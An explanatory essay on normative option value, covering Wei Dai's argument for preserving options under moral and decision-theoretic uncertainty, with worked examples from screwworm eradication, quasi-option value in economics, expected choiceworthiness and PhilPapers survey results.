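# Normative option value: keeping choices open while the right theory of value and rationality is unknown

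## What is normative option value, and why preserve it?

Normative option value is the ability to do the best thing later, whatever that turns out to be. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (one of several rival theories of rational choice), used the phrase in 2025 in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He argued that because nobody is close to knowing what makes anything valuable or any decision rational, the most important thing for now is to build up this ability and avoid losing it. Economists had long put a value on being able to delay an irreversible choice, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued by 2013 that people unsure of their ultimate aims should protect their capacity to recognise value and steer towards it.

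A current dispute about a parasitic fly is a small example of the kind of choice at issue. The New World screwworm lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae burrow into the flesh and eat it, causing infections that can kill the host. The United States eradicated the fly decades ago by releasing vast numbers of sterilised flies, which mated with wild ones and produced no offspring. FactCheck.org reported in *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) that the Department of Agriculture announced a confirmed case in a Texas calf on 3 June 2026. Geneticists have made a strain whose female larvae die unless they get the antibiotic tetracycline. If they coupled that trait to a gene drive, a genetic device that passes a trait to nearly all offspring, they might be able to wipe out the species everywhere.

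Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, found that most of the practical considerations favour eradicating the fly. It causes a great deal of suffering, some research suggests that it is not ecologically vital, and its absence is not known to have caused much environmental harm in North and Central America. The main consideration against eradication is the species' intrinsic value, meaning any worth it has in itself, apart from its use to anyone. Claims about such value are, in their words, "highly contested". Most of the group, though not all, found the case for eradication compelling. A column from the Prindle Institute (2026) treated the ethics of using a gene drive in this way as still up for debate. Choosing a broad moral outlook does not settle such cases either. According to *The ethics of species extinctions*, arguments that start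 from whole ecosystems can support some extinctions and condemn others, and so can arguments that start from creatures able to feel.

More fieldwork would show how far the fly holds deer numbers in check, but not whether a species has value in itself. The eradicators might be wrong about that. Kaebnick and colleagues use "full extinction" to mean eradication everywhere except in holding facilities. If later generations came to think the extinction was wrong, they could restore the fly from a laboratory colony, as long as the colony had not been destroyed too. The colony's option value is its worth to people who do not yet know whether they will want it.

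### The basic concepts

Not knowing how many deer there are is empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about ordinary facts. Not knowing whether a species matters in itself is normative uncertainty, which Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Expected value under normative uncertainty*, describe as "uncertainty about the standard of evaluation". They note that people commonly face both at once.

The question about species raises another about what would make any answer to it correct. This second question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Some philosophers think there are moral facts to discover. Non-cognitivists think a sentence like "extinction is wrong" expresses something like an attitude, and so is neither true nor false. Dai considers non-cognitivism plausible but thinks nobody is entitled to be very sure of it.

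Decision theory, the theory of how a rational agent chooses given its beliefs and values, is unsettled too. Its most familiar rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about whether this rule holds when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous, and about how to apply it when someone else can predict the choice. Dai uses "normativity" to cover both values and decision theory, so his uncertainty is broader than the kind moral philosophers usually discuss and includes how one ought to choose while uncertain.

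Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. It exists only when the costs and benefits are uncertain, new information may arrive, and the decision can be delayed. A farmer who will never learn anything more about a field gains no option value by putting off the decision to pave it. The economists who developed the idea were mostly thinking of empirical information, such as future prices or the uses of a wilderness. Dai's version applies the idea to discoveries about what is worth wanting.

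Two more terms describe the largest losses of options. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, as might happen under a world government that nobody could remove. Extinction would leave nobody to make choices. People living under lock-in may be numerous and rich but unable to change course, even if some of them realize that the course is bad.

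### Dai's argument

Dai defined normative option value as "the ability to eventually do the best thing with the most resources". His case for preserving it grew out of a remark that people on LessWrong win esteem by pointing out where others have not been careful or sceptical enough. He thought himself lucky to have found a community with that habit, because he regards careful philosophical reasoning as the true form of moral progress. He asked how anyone could know that a moral change was for the better if it came about in some other way. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that political activism, psychology and emotional health matter about as much. Dai replied that none of these is what currently holds moral progress back. In his view, the strongest conclusion that careful reasoning has reached so far is that we are still very far from knowing what normativity consists of, so the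 priority is to protect and accumulate normative option value. He called this an "interim morality" and blamed its small following on most people's lack of interest in working out normativity by careful reasoning.

Dai's definition combines the ability to find out what is best and still be free to do it with the resources that determine how much of it gets done. Either can exist without the other. A community of sages might work out the whole of ethics on a planet whose land and energy an indifferent empire has already used up. The empire might have a galaxy at its disposal but never learn what to do with it, because its constitution forbids anyone to question the founders' creed. Both score badly on Dai's definition. The two parts can also compete. A government that suppresses open debate to grow faster gains resources but gives up some of its chance of learning what they are for. The definition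 provides no way to weigh one part against the other. It also leaves open who should hold the ability and when they should use it, so a great deal depends on the later holders, the people or institutions that control the resources when someone finally makes the choice.

In the same comment, Dai posted a longer version of the argument, written by Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro after some back and forth with him. He presented it as a more complete statement of his argument and said readers could ignore it if his own writing seemed clear enough. The phrase "interim strategy" is the model's, as is the warning against committing prematurely to a detailed value system, which Ngo quoted in his reply to Dai. The link to existential risk also appears only in the longer version, which lists unaligned AI, pandemics and nuclear war among the most significant threats to option value and describes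 reducing them as the urgent task. Since Dai published the text as a version of his argument, it is fair to hold him to its substance, but not to its exact wording.

Neither version comes with numbered premises. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. We are deeply uncertain both about what is valuable and about what makes a choice rational.
2. There is a real chance of learning more about these things.
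3. Some acts available now are irreversible, and would rule out things that may later prove to be best.
4. Keeping options open costs less than it gains.
5. Therefore preserving and accumulating options should come first, ahead of acting on any particular theory of value.

Dai states the deep uncertainty outright. He only implies that we could learn more, through the word "eventually" and his trust in careful reasoning. Only the Gemini text makes irreversibility explicit, describing existential catastrophes as permanently ruling out any desirable future. Neither version argues that the benefits of keeping options open outweigh the drawbacks. That argument is needed because a choice can be uncertain and irreversible but still too urgent to put off.

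The extinction cases show how much depends on the harm done by waiting. Malaria, which *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes carry, kills more than half a million people a year. Kaebnick and colleagues think that nobody has to decide to exterminate the mosquito, since ending malaria requires eliminating only the parasite inside it. Bed nets, better health care, the new vaccine and perhaps a gene drive that stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite might together be enough. If they are, the question of the mosquito's own worth can stay open with little loss. The screwworm is a harder case because the fly is itself the parasite. Releasing sterile flies across South America is probably too expensive with present methods, and the recent resurgence suggests that only complete eradication would last. While people consider the value of species, screwworm larvae continue to eat animals alive.

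Critics object to each premise. Anyone with a firm moral theory will deny that the uncertainty is deep (premise 1). A non-cognitivist in the same thread doubted that there is anything to learn, because they considered moral questions too ill-defined to have one right answer (premise 2). Another problem is cluelessness, which means having no grounds to judge whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. It makes it hard to say which acts close off the options that matter (premise 3). Rozendal, in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, disputes the gain from preserving options in the case that the Gemini text treats as most urgent, and much of that dispute is about whether the later holders would use their options well (premise 4). Others point to the harm that continues while everyone waits, which must be weighed against the gain in the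 same premise.

The remaining objections concern the conclusion. Ngo thinks that familiar rules of thumb, such as upholding democracy and free speech, already lead to much the same conduct, in which case the principle adds little. A more theoretical worry is that "keep your options open when uncertain" is itself advice about rational choice, a subject on which the argument assumes we are ignorant. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, gives this worry some technical support. Russell found that two equally natural principles are inconsistent with each other, namely that learning normative truths is useful and that learning empirical truths is useful. The first seems reasonable because we would expect better decisions to turn out better on balance, and a defender of option value would like to rely on both.

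### Caution and best guesses

Ordinary caution starts from a settled idea of harm. An engineer who overbuilds a bridge knows that collapse would be bad and is unsure only about the loads. Kaebnick and colleagues are cautious in this way about using a gene drive to clear rats from islands where they threaten endangered birds. The group would not permit the drive if it carried a non-negligible risk of wiping out the rat species worldwide, because they already count that loss as a harm.

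Dai is worried about being wrong about what counts as a harm. A cautious person tends to do less, but someone who took "accumulate" seriously would often try to acquire more wealth and knowledge, since whatever turns out to be best may require them. Doing nothing is also risky, because a society that refused every new technology might keep its present values but lose the means of acting on better ones.

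Suppose a minister deciding whether to exterminate the screwworm gives 70% credence to the view that a species has no value in itself and 30% to the view that it has a great deal. If she acts on the theory she finds most likely, she exterminates the screwworm, and the 30% plays no part in her decision. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that, at least where the theories' verdicts are comparable, she should instead choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is the average of how strongly each theory favours the act, weighted by her credence in each theory. Say (the figures are invented) that extermination scores +10 on the first view and −20 on the second, while leaving the screwworm alone scores zero on both. The average for extermination is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so it narrowly wins. If extermination scored −40 on the second view, its average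 would be −5, and she should leave the screwworm alone.

In both calculations the minister compares two acts and decides today. Dai's argument supports a third act, which is to hold the fly back with sterile releases where she can afford them, keep developing the genetic method, and decide once the question about species is clearer. The averaging rule allows her to consider that act too, and a defender of option value may well use the rule to show that the delay is worthwhile. Dai plainly disagrees with the minister who acts on her best guess. His disagreement with the minister who averages is subtler, because she assumes that averaging is the right way to choose between theories, and he thinks nobody yet knows that either.

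## How does keeping a choice open gain value?

A minister who uses sterile flies to hold back the screwworm while philosophers argue about species is paying to keep open a choice she may never use. Economists have two accounts of what she gets for her money, both called option value, and Dai's argument depends on the later one.

The earlier account comes from Burton Weisbrod, who in 1964 imagined a private owner running a park like Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money, so by ordinary efficiency reasoning the park should close. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) recounts Weisbrod's objection that many people who are not visiting now, and may never visit, would pay to be able to go one day. The owner cannot collect this money, because anyone who refuses to pay can still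 visit later if the park survives. If the money would have covered the shortfall, closing the park is a mistake. Reiling and Anderson think such payments matter only if people are unsure whether they will ever want the good, it cannot be stored, it has no substitute, and restarting production would be extremely expensive.

Other economists came to see the payment as a kind of insurance premium. Larson and McConnell (1988), in *Toward a New Option Value*, define option value as the difference between two risk premiums, the discounts that a risk-averse person applies to an uncertain future with the park and to one without it. They add that John Krutilla, who wrote the classic essay on the problem, was especially interested in people who do not know what their own tastes will be, which is closer to Dai's subject than uncertainty about prices. But a premium of this kind disappears for anyone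 who does not mind risk, and it can be negative.

### The two-period formula

The later account appeared in 1974 in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value to distinguish it from Weisbrod's option value. It requires an irreversible choice and some prospect of learning, but not an aversion to risk.

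Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case. The owner of a tract of land must decide now whether to develop it and, if it is still wild, decide again later. Development is permanent. The later benefit of preserving the land (P) and the later benefit of developing it (D) are both uncertain today, but the owner will know them by the time of the second decision. An owner who ignores this future knowledge works with the averages, E[P] and E[D], and expects to get the larger of the two. An owner who takes it into account expects to pick whichever benefit really is larger, and the average of that is E[max(P, D)]. The option value is the difference:

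option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

This value is never negative, because an informed owner can always do what an uninformed one would have done, and will sometimes do better. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never harms someone who maximises expected value rests on the same inequality. The benefits can be sums of money, so the owner's attitude to risk does not matter. Fisher concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the averages anyway.

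The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest as an example. Preserving the forest permanently yields 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it for farming yields 140 either way. For illustration, suppose the odds are even and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Preserving it permanently is then worth 190 on average. Waiting one period, then keeping the forest only if it proves valuable, is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230. By Fisher's formula, the option value is 230 − 190 = 40, and waiting is worth 30 more than clearing at once. A positive option value favours waiting, but other considerations can outweigh it. If clearing at once were worth 250, the option value would still be 40, but the owner should clear the forest.

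The simple result also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions need modifying when the owner can develop any fraction of the land. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the tendency to hold back from irreversible investment is more widespread than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. These qualifications matter for Dai's principle because a society can spend some of its resources now and keep the rest.

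There is little evidence on how large the effect is. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the compensation people implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

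### From forests to moral theories

The formula can be applied to ethics, where the unknown is which moral theory is true rather than what the forest contains. Suppose a trustee has 60% credence in theory A and 40% in theory B. Spending her endowment according to the true theory produces 100 units of value, and spending it according to the false one produces none. If she has to act now, she should follow A, for an expected value of 60 units.

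Now suppose she can wait. Waiting costs her a fraction c of the endowment and reveals the true theory with probability q. If no answer arrives, she follows A after all. On average, waiting yields:

(1 − c) × [100q + 60(1 − q)]

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.1, this comes to 0.9 × 80 = 72, so she should wait. Waiting is better until c reaches 0.25, when it is worth 0.75 × 80 = 60, the same as acting at once. The example assumes that she can wait only once and that she, or whoever has replaced her by then, will act on the answer.

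Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on. Apart from the changes listed, q is 0.5 and c is 0.1.

| Case | Best act now | Waiting | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 60 | 72 | 25% |
| No chance of learning (q = 0) | 60 | 54 | none |
| Certain to learn (q = 1) | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Credence of 90% in A | 90 | 85.5 | about 5% |
| Following the false theory still yields 80 | 92 | 86.4 | about 4% |
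| Choice fully reversible | 80 | 72 | none |

When q is zero, a trustee who waits ends up following A with less money. So deep uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. Someone who thinks she can never learn the truth about value should act on her best guess today, however poor it is. Waiting is also pointless if the trustee is already nearly sure of A, because she would probably still follow A afterwards.

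Disagreement between the theories matters only so far as it affects what the trustee can achieve. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it counts for nothing. Giving the man the whole vial is worth 100 on either view. Giving it all to the chimpanzees is worth 200 if their welfare counts and nothing if it doesn't. If she splits it, the man recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees partly, which is worth 199 or 99. Splitting averages 149, while each of the other options averages 100. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless not to split the drug, even though splitting is not the best act on either view. He stipulates that she cannot learn more, but if she could learn for certain which view is true, her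 average would rise by only one unit, to 150, because splitting is nearly as good as the best act on each view.

If the choice is fully reversible, the trustee still gains from learning but not from waiting. She can follow A today and switch to B if B turns out to be true, which gives her the expected 80 without any loss from delay. Most real choices are partly reversible. Suppose she could recover a fraction r of the money after a mistake. Acting now would then be worth 60 + 20r, which exceeds the 72 from waiting if she can recover more than 60%. Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter points out that postponing action on global warming avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Reiling and Anderson raise a similar doubt about Weisbrod's version, arguing that if a wild valley has option value, the output of the dam that would flood it may have option value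 too.

MacAskill takes human extinction to be the most important application, and both the stakes and the expected loss from delay are extreme there. Suppose someone has 80% credence that creating new people is bad and 20% that it is equally good. If humanity lasts another two million years, with ten billion lives per century, 2 × 10^14 people are still to come, and she thinks it would probably be better if they never existed. MacAskill argues that she should still want humanity to survive for now. Three hundred years of research that settled the question would add 3 × 10^10 lives, for an expected loss of 2.4 × 10^10 units. But it would also give her a 20% chance of saving a future worth 2 × 10^14 units, for an expected gain of 4 × 10^13. Humanity could still choose to die out after the research, but it could not reverse its extinction. On these figures, even a one-in-two-thousand chance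 of learning the answer would justify the wait, provided that people then acted on what they had learned.

Eleven years before Dai's comment, he applied the same reasoning more broadly, writing that option value is a reason to leave fossil fuels in the ground, preserve irreplaceable art and monuments, and grow the economy's resources instead of consuming them. Growing resources is close to Dai's "accumulate". In the trustee's case, it would make c negative, because an endowment that grew while she waited would make waiting worthwhile even if she learned nothing.

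### Putting two theories on one scale

Averaging an act's scores across theories, as the minister did to find its expected choiceworthiness, makes sense only if the scores are in the same units. In the trustee's example, scoring success as 100 on either theory assumed that the units were the same.

Carr explains in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* why philosophers dispute this assumption. A theory's scores show which acts it ranks higher and how the gaps between them compare. If we multiplied all the scores by ten, or added a thousand to each, they would still represent the same theory, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Nothing in a theory determines how its units convert into those of another. For example, if only happiness has value on one theory and only virtue has value on the other, neither theory provides a way to convert between their units,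 so averaging their scores would be meaningless.

The exchange rate between moral theories can decide a case by itself. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give an example in which ordinary morality scores a chicken dinner at 99 and a vegetarian one at 10. A rival view, on which all animals are equal, can be put on the same scale in two ways. One raises the chicken's interests to the level of a human's, so the chicken dinner scores −9,900 and the vegetarian dinner still scores 10. The other lowers the human's interests to the level of a chicken's, so the chicken dinner scores −0.99 and the vegetarian dinner 0.001. Credence of 1% in animal equality is enough to make the vegetarian dinner the better choice under the first scaling, while even 80% is not enough under the second.

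A defender of option value needs some exchange rate between A and B to justify waiting, but she can be wrong about it by a large factor and still be right to wait. Suppose that success is worth 100 if A is true and x if B is true, and keep q at 0.5 and c at 0.1. Waiting then beats the best immediate act for any x between about 33 and 675. If x is lower, too little depends on B to make a delay worthwhile. If x is higher, so much depends on B that the trustee should act on B at once, even though she thinks A is more likely.

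Philosophers have proposed several ways to put the theories on a common scale. Carr's survey includes Jacob Ross's suggestion to find two outcomes on which the theories agree and use the gap between them as a common unit. Ted Lockhart would match up the best and worst available acts on each theory, which is in effect what the trustee's example does. MacAskill holds that degrees of choiceworthiness are real properties of acts, much as electric charge is a property of objects, so two theories can attribute more or less of the same thing to an act. Carr finds objections to all of these proposals but thinks there is reason for optimism. She prefers an approach that avoids comparing theories, in which the agent spreads her credence directly over how choiceworthy each act might really be and averages those figures.

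MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that theories are often comparable, and recommend averaging in those cases. Where theories have meaningful gaps between scores but no common unit, they would rescale the scores so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of spread. A and B, whose scores mirror each other, would then have equal stakes, as the example assumed. For theories that only rank acts, they use a voting method called the Borda rule, which scores each act by the number of alternatives ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

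Carr calls theories of this last kind the "hard problem". She doubts that anyone should take a purely ordinal theory seriously. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not represent the bombing as far worse than either gift. She thinks it more plausible that some theories are imprecise, with a range of scores where others have a single number. For the trustee, an imprecise theory B would mean a range of values for x. If the whole range lay between 33 and 675, waiting would be better on every permissible scaling. A purely ordinal theory would put no limits on x. Carr accepts that decision rules that can handle such theories would be extraordinarily permissive. They would generally forbid an act only if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in one.

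### What moral research is worth

The trustee could also pay for research instead of just waiting for an answer. If the research raised q from 0.5 to 0.6, waiting would be worth 75.6 instead of 72, so she should be willing to spend up to almost 5% of her remaining endowment on it.

*Moral Uncertainty* uses this method to estimate the value of moral information, which it defines as anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a fundamental moral claim. Suppose the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would use it to provide 100,000 years of healthy life, at $100 each. A campaign against battery cages would use it to get 380 million hens out of cages for about a year each. She is 99% sure that this has no value, but has 1% credence that each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000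 healthy human years, so she should fund the malaria charity. If she could first find out for certain whether the hens matter, there is a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaign and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million more healthy human years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 of those years to her, or $3.7 million. If paying for it reduced the amount she could give away, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of the $10 million on it.

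Real inquiry is fallible, and its value drops quickly as it becomes less reliable. If the weight of philosophical opinion is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million, or 18.5% of a fixed budget. At 75% reliability it is worth about $299,000, or 2.9%. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even a verdict in favour of the hens would raise her credence only to 2.3%, below the roughly 2.6% she would need to change her mind.

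In a second example, a student named Sophie is choosing between earning money for her family as a lawyer and saving strangers' lives through aid work. She is 95% confident that helping her family matters a hundred times more than helping strangers, and 5% confident that the two matter equally. On the book's figures, she should be willing to spend up to a little over sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics, if that would settle the question. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years.

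The credences in both examples are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If the foundation's head had 0.1% credence in the value of helping hens instead of 1%, perfect information would be worth $370,000 instead of $3.7 million. In an earlier version of the example, MacAskill had a foundation with $2.25 billion choosing between malaria and factory farming, and concluded that it should be willing to spend about 38% of its budget on finding out which to choose. Such examples show that moral information can be worth a great deal, which is all he and his co-authors claim, but not how much it is usually worth.

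MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord end their book with a bolder argument. They find it plausible that "the greatest priority for humanity, now, is to work out what matters most", and estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its annual product, or about $60 billion, on asking what people ought to do. They admit that the typical moral philosopher may have almost no influence, but say the average is high because a few, such as Locke, Mill and Marx, have had so much. MacAskill had noted in his thesis that such influence can also do great harm if a philosopher spreads seductive but bad arguments.

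Dai emphasizes protecting the ability to act on the answer, while they emphasize finding it. Both are needed, because research doesn't help the foundation if the results arrive after it has spent the $10 million, and the foundation gains nothing by holding the money if nobody is doing the research.

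## How little is known, and is there anything to find out?

Dai's first two premises are that people are deeply unsure what is valuable and how to choose, and that they could become less unsure. A survey of philosophers gives some evidence about both.

### What philosophers believe

Philosophers ought to be the people most likely to know which theory of value and rationality is right. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey they ran in late 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. They invited 7,685 people, most of them regular staff of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and the rest philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and about 80% said they belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates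 English-speaking departments.

They were split three ways on the general theory of ethics. 37% supported virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% supported deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31% supported consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. These figures include people who only lean towards a view and people who chose more than one. They agreed more about whether moral facts exist. 62% favoured moral realism, roughly the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and 26% favoured anti-realism.

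Newcomb's problem is a standard test of theories of rational choice. A very reliable predictor offers someone a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and she may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Taking both brings an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box holds, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million. Among philosophers with an opinion on the problem, 39% would take both boxes, 31% would take one, and about 30% gave some other answer. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, another 714 people, 40% of the sample, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

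Specialists in decision theory favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem more strongly than other philosophers do, while Dai's theory recommends taking only one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post about the survey, asks why academic decision theorists disagree so much with decision theorists on LessWrong.

Bourget and Chalmers had asked philosophers the same questions in 2009. To compare the two years fairly, they looked only at similar departments, counted only people who chose a single answer, and included in the total those who skipped the question. That makes these percentages lower than the ones above.

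| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Newcomb: one box | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Newcomb: two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% |

The falls for deontology and consequentialism may partly reflect the form, which in 2020 made it easier to endorse several views at once.

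If just one of the three ethical theories is true, at least 63% of these philosophers neither accept it nor lean towards it. Years of professional training evidently don't guarantee the right answer, and anyone who feels sure of a theory needs some reason to think she has done better than the philosophers surveyed. The survey supports Dai on this point.

People with different ethical theories often agree about cases, so the survey does not show that philosophers know nothing about ethics. Of the respondents, 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. Similarly, 77% would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant but illusory experiences, and 13% would enter it. The survey also does not show how unsure each philosopher is, because the totals combine firm acceptance with mere leaning. Some disagreement may not even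 involve a mistake in reasoning, since 70% of those who answered think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. That is little help to a minister who wants to know whether a species matters in itself, because at least one of the two is still wrong if there is a truth about it.

Agreement among philosophers wouldn't prove much either. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 78% of the philosophers of religion who took a side believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject, and Bourget and Chalmers say their data cannot settle which. They also found that the share of philosophers willing to divert a trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had already considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop one. Order effects this strong seem to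 be rare, but a verdict that depends on the order of the questions is poor evidence. The survey also had no questions from non-Western traditions, so the real range of opinion is probably wider than it appears.

The uncertainty about ethical theory and rational choice is deep, but there is less of it about many particular cases. Dai could add that the cases he cares about are unfamiliar, so philosophers have fewer shared judgements to rely on.

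### Six possibilities

Whether the uncertainty can shrink depends on what there is to find out. Dai listed six possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, an old LessWrong post that he still refers people to, but did not say how likely he thought each one was.

1. There are facts about what everyone should value. Advanced civilisations tend to discover them, so most intelligent beings end up wanting similar things.
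2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings can discover them and feel their pull, but only with part of their minds. They end up with some shared moral values and some values of their own.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there is a right way to turn a person's emotions, drives and vague or circular intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There is no right way to do this either, but anyone who reflects for long enough will settle on one set of values, which she can reasonably call her own.
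5. Reflection does not settle down like this. Where a person ends up depends on accidents, such as whether she had a cup of coffee first or which argument she happened to meet first. There are still facts about what is rational.
6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational.

One reader objected that these were just six untestable guesses out of countless possible ones. Another reader, professionally trained in the subject, could not think of any that differed significantly from the six.

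Dai's argument is strongest if there are facts about what everyone should value (alternatives 1 and 2). "The best thing" is then the same for everyone, so one generation's discovery is just as useful to the next, and it matters less whose descendants hold the resources. If every advanced civilisation tends to find the same values and act on them, it hardly matters whether the later holders are human. That slightly weakens the case for protecting humanity in particular, since another civilisation might eventually do the best thing with our galaxy.

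If the facts motivate only part of the mind, people may learn what is best and do something else. If the trustee in the basic example might learn the truth and still carry on with theory A, then on the same figures waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that she would act on what she learned is more than one in three. Philosophers are almost evenly divided on the related question of whether moral judgements motivate people by their nature. Of Bourget and Chalmers' respondents, 41% favoured the view that they do and 39% favoured the view that they don't.

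On the next two alternatives, the best thing to do differs from person to person. On alternative 3, a person might reflect badly and settle firmly on values that are wrong for her. On alternative 4, whatever values she settles on are right for her. In either case the trustee has something to discover, and waiting can be worthwhile in much the same way as before, provided she is still in charge when the answer is found. If a successor has replaced her by then, the successor will discover the successor's values, not hers. The trustee may be happy to leave the money on those terms, but that is closer to making a gift than to keeping her own options open. If either alternative is true, Dai's definition of normative option value needs to specify whose best thing is meant, and it currently doesn't.

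A commenter on Dai's post suggested that most humans might want similar things once their preferences were consistent, even if other intelligent beings did not. That would make the problem smaller, because one generation could usefully wait on behalf of another.

If reflection does not settle down (alternative 5), there is little reason to wait. Suppose accidents would lead the trustee to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time, and she would wholeheartedly endorse whichever she reached. She could adopt A today with as much authority as she would ever have. Waiting would cost her a tenth of her endowment without giving her a better answer. She might still gain from waiting if every route led her to reject certain views, for instance because they depended on a factual mistake.

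If there are no normative facts at all (alternative 6), there is no best option to preserve, and it isn't true that anyone ought to keep options open. People might still want to, but those who didn't would not be making a mistake.

### Deferring to a wiser self

Many anti-realists still feel that they could be wrong about ethics. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor (2022) tries to explain what they could be wrong about. He thinks someone unsure what morality requires cannot also be confident that there is a moral reality, because she has not seen it clearly enough to know it is there. This does not seem to follow, since a detective can be certain that a murder had a culprit without knowing who it was. But Gloor's account of uncertainty among people who doubt moral realism does not depend on this claim.

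On Gloor's account, such a person is unsure about her "idealized values", meaning what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. Being morally uncertain means distrusting her present intuitions and deferring to that wiser self. Gloor imagines how she might find out what her wiser self would think. She retires to a comfortable house with unlimited time and a well-meaning, superintelligent AI adviser. She can run experiments on simulated copies of herself, for example to see whether reading the same philosophers in a different order would have changed her values. The values she states at the end are the ones she should have been deferring to all along.

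This works well if her idealized values are there to be discovered, which is roughly Dai's alternative 4. But they may be under-defined, in which case she might come out of the house still undecided, or small changes in the set-up might lead her to quite different convictions. Gloor thinks the truth is somewhere between discovery and invention, and that people underestimate how much they would have to invent. In a 2025 discussion with Dai, under a LessWrong post called *Reminder*, he summarized his position as "morality is real but under-defined". On this view, there are several defensible ways to spell out what it means to do good impartially, and many clearly wrong ones.

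Gloor accepts that deferring makes sense for anyone who doesn't fully understand the options. Civilisations have changed their moral attitudes enormously, and decent, intelligent people have often failed to notice that they were living through a moral catastrophe. Scientific findings can also undermine a moral view. For example, the neuroscience of pleasure might do this for someone with a naive picture of what motivates people.

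He also thinks some people have good reasons to form convictions early. Setting up the reflection takes judgement, such as deciding whether the person in the house should have company, which might sway her, or be alone, which might make her lonely and strange. With no poverty or illness around her, she may be less likely to devote herself to fighting them. If she trusts herself to decide now how to set up the reflection, she could reasonably trust some of her moral intuitions too. The process might also go badly wrong, because she might lose centuries to simulated pleasures or accept an argument because it exploits a quirk of the human mind. A person who already cares deeply about something may not want to expose it to these risks. Gloor quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's conclusion that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now".

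He says anti-realists can be wrong about their own values, so supposing otherwise is a bad reason to form convictions early. But he also thinks people have no good reason to put off forming them just because others have different intuitions or because every choice feels a bit arbitrary, since that feeling might never go away.

Dai was not persuaded. In a comment on Gloor's post, he asked how it could be safe to form moral convictions while so confused about matters such as consciousness. In the *Reminder* discussion, he asked whether Gloor would have advised people a thousand years ago to lock in their basic assumptions about how to reason and, if not, why Gloor shouldn't wait a thousand years himself. Future thinkers might be able to find out where a century of thought based on a set of assumptions would lead before deciding whether to adopt it.

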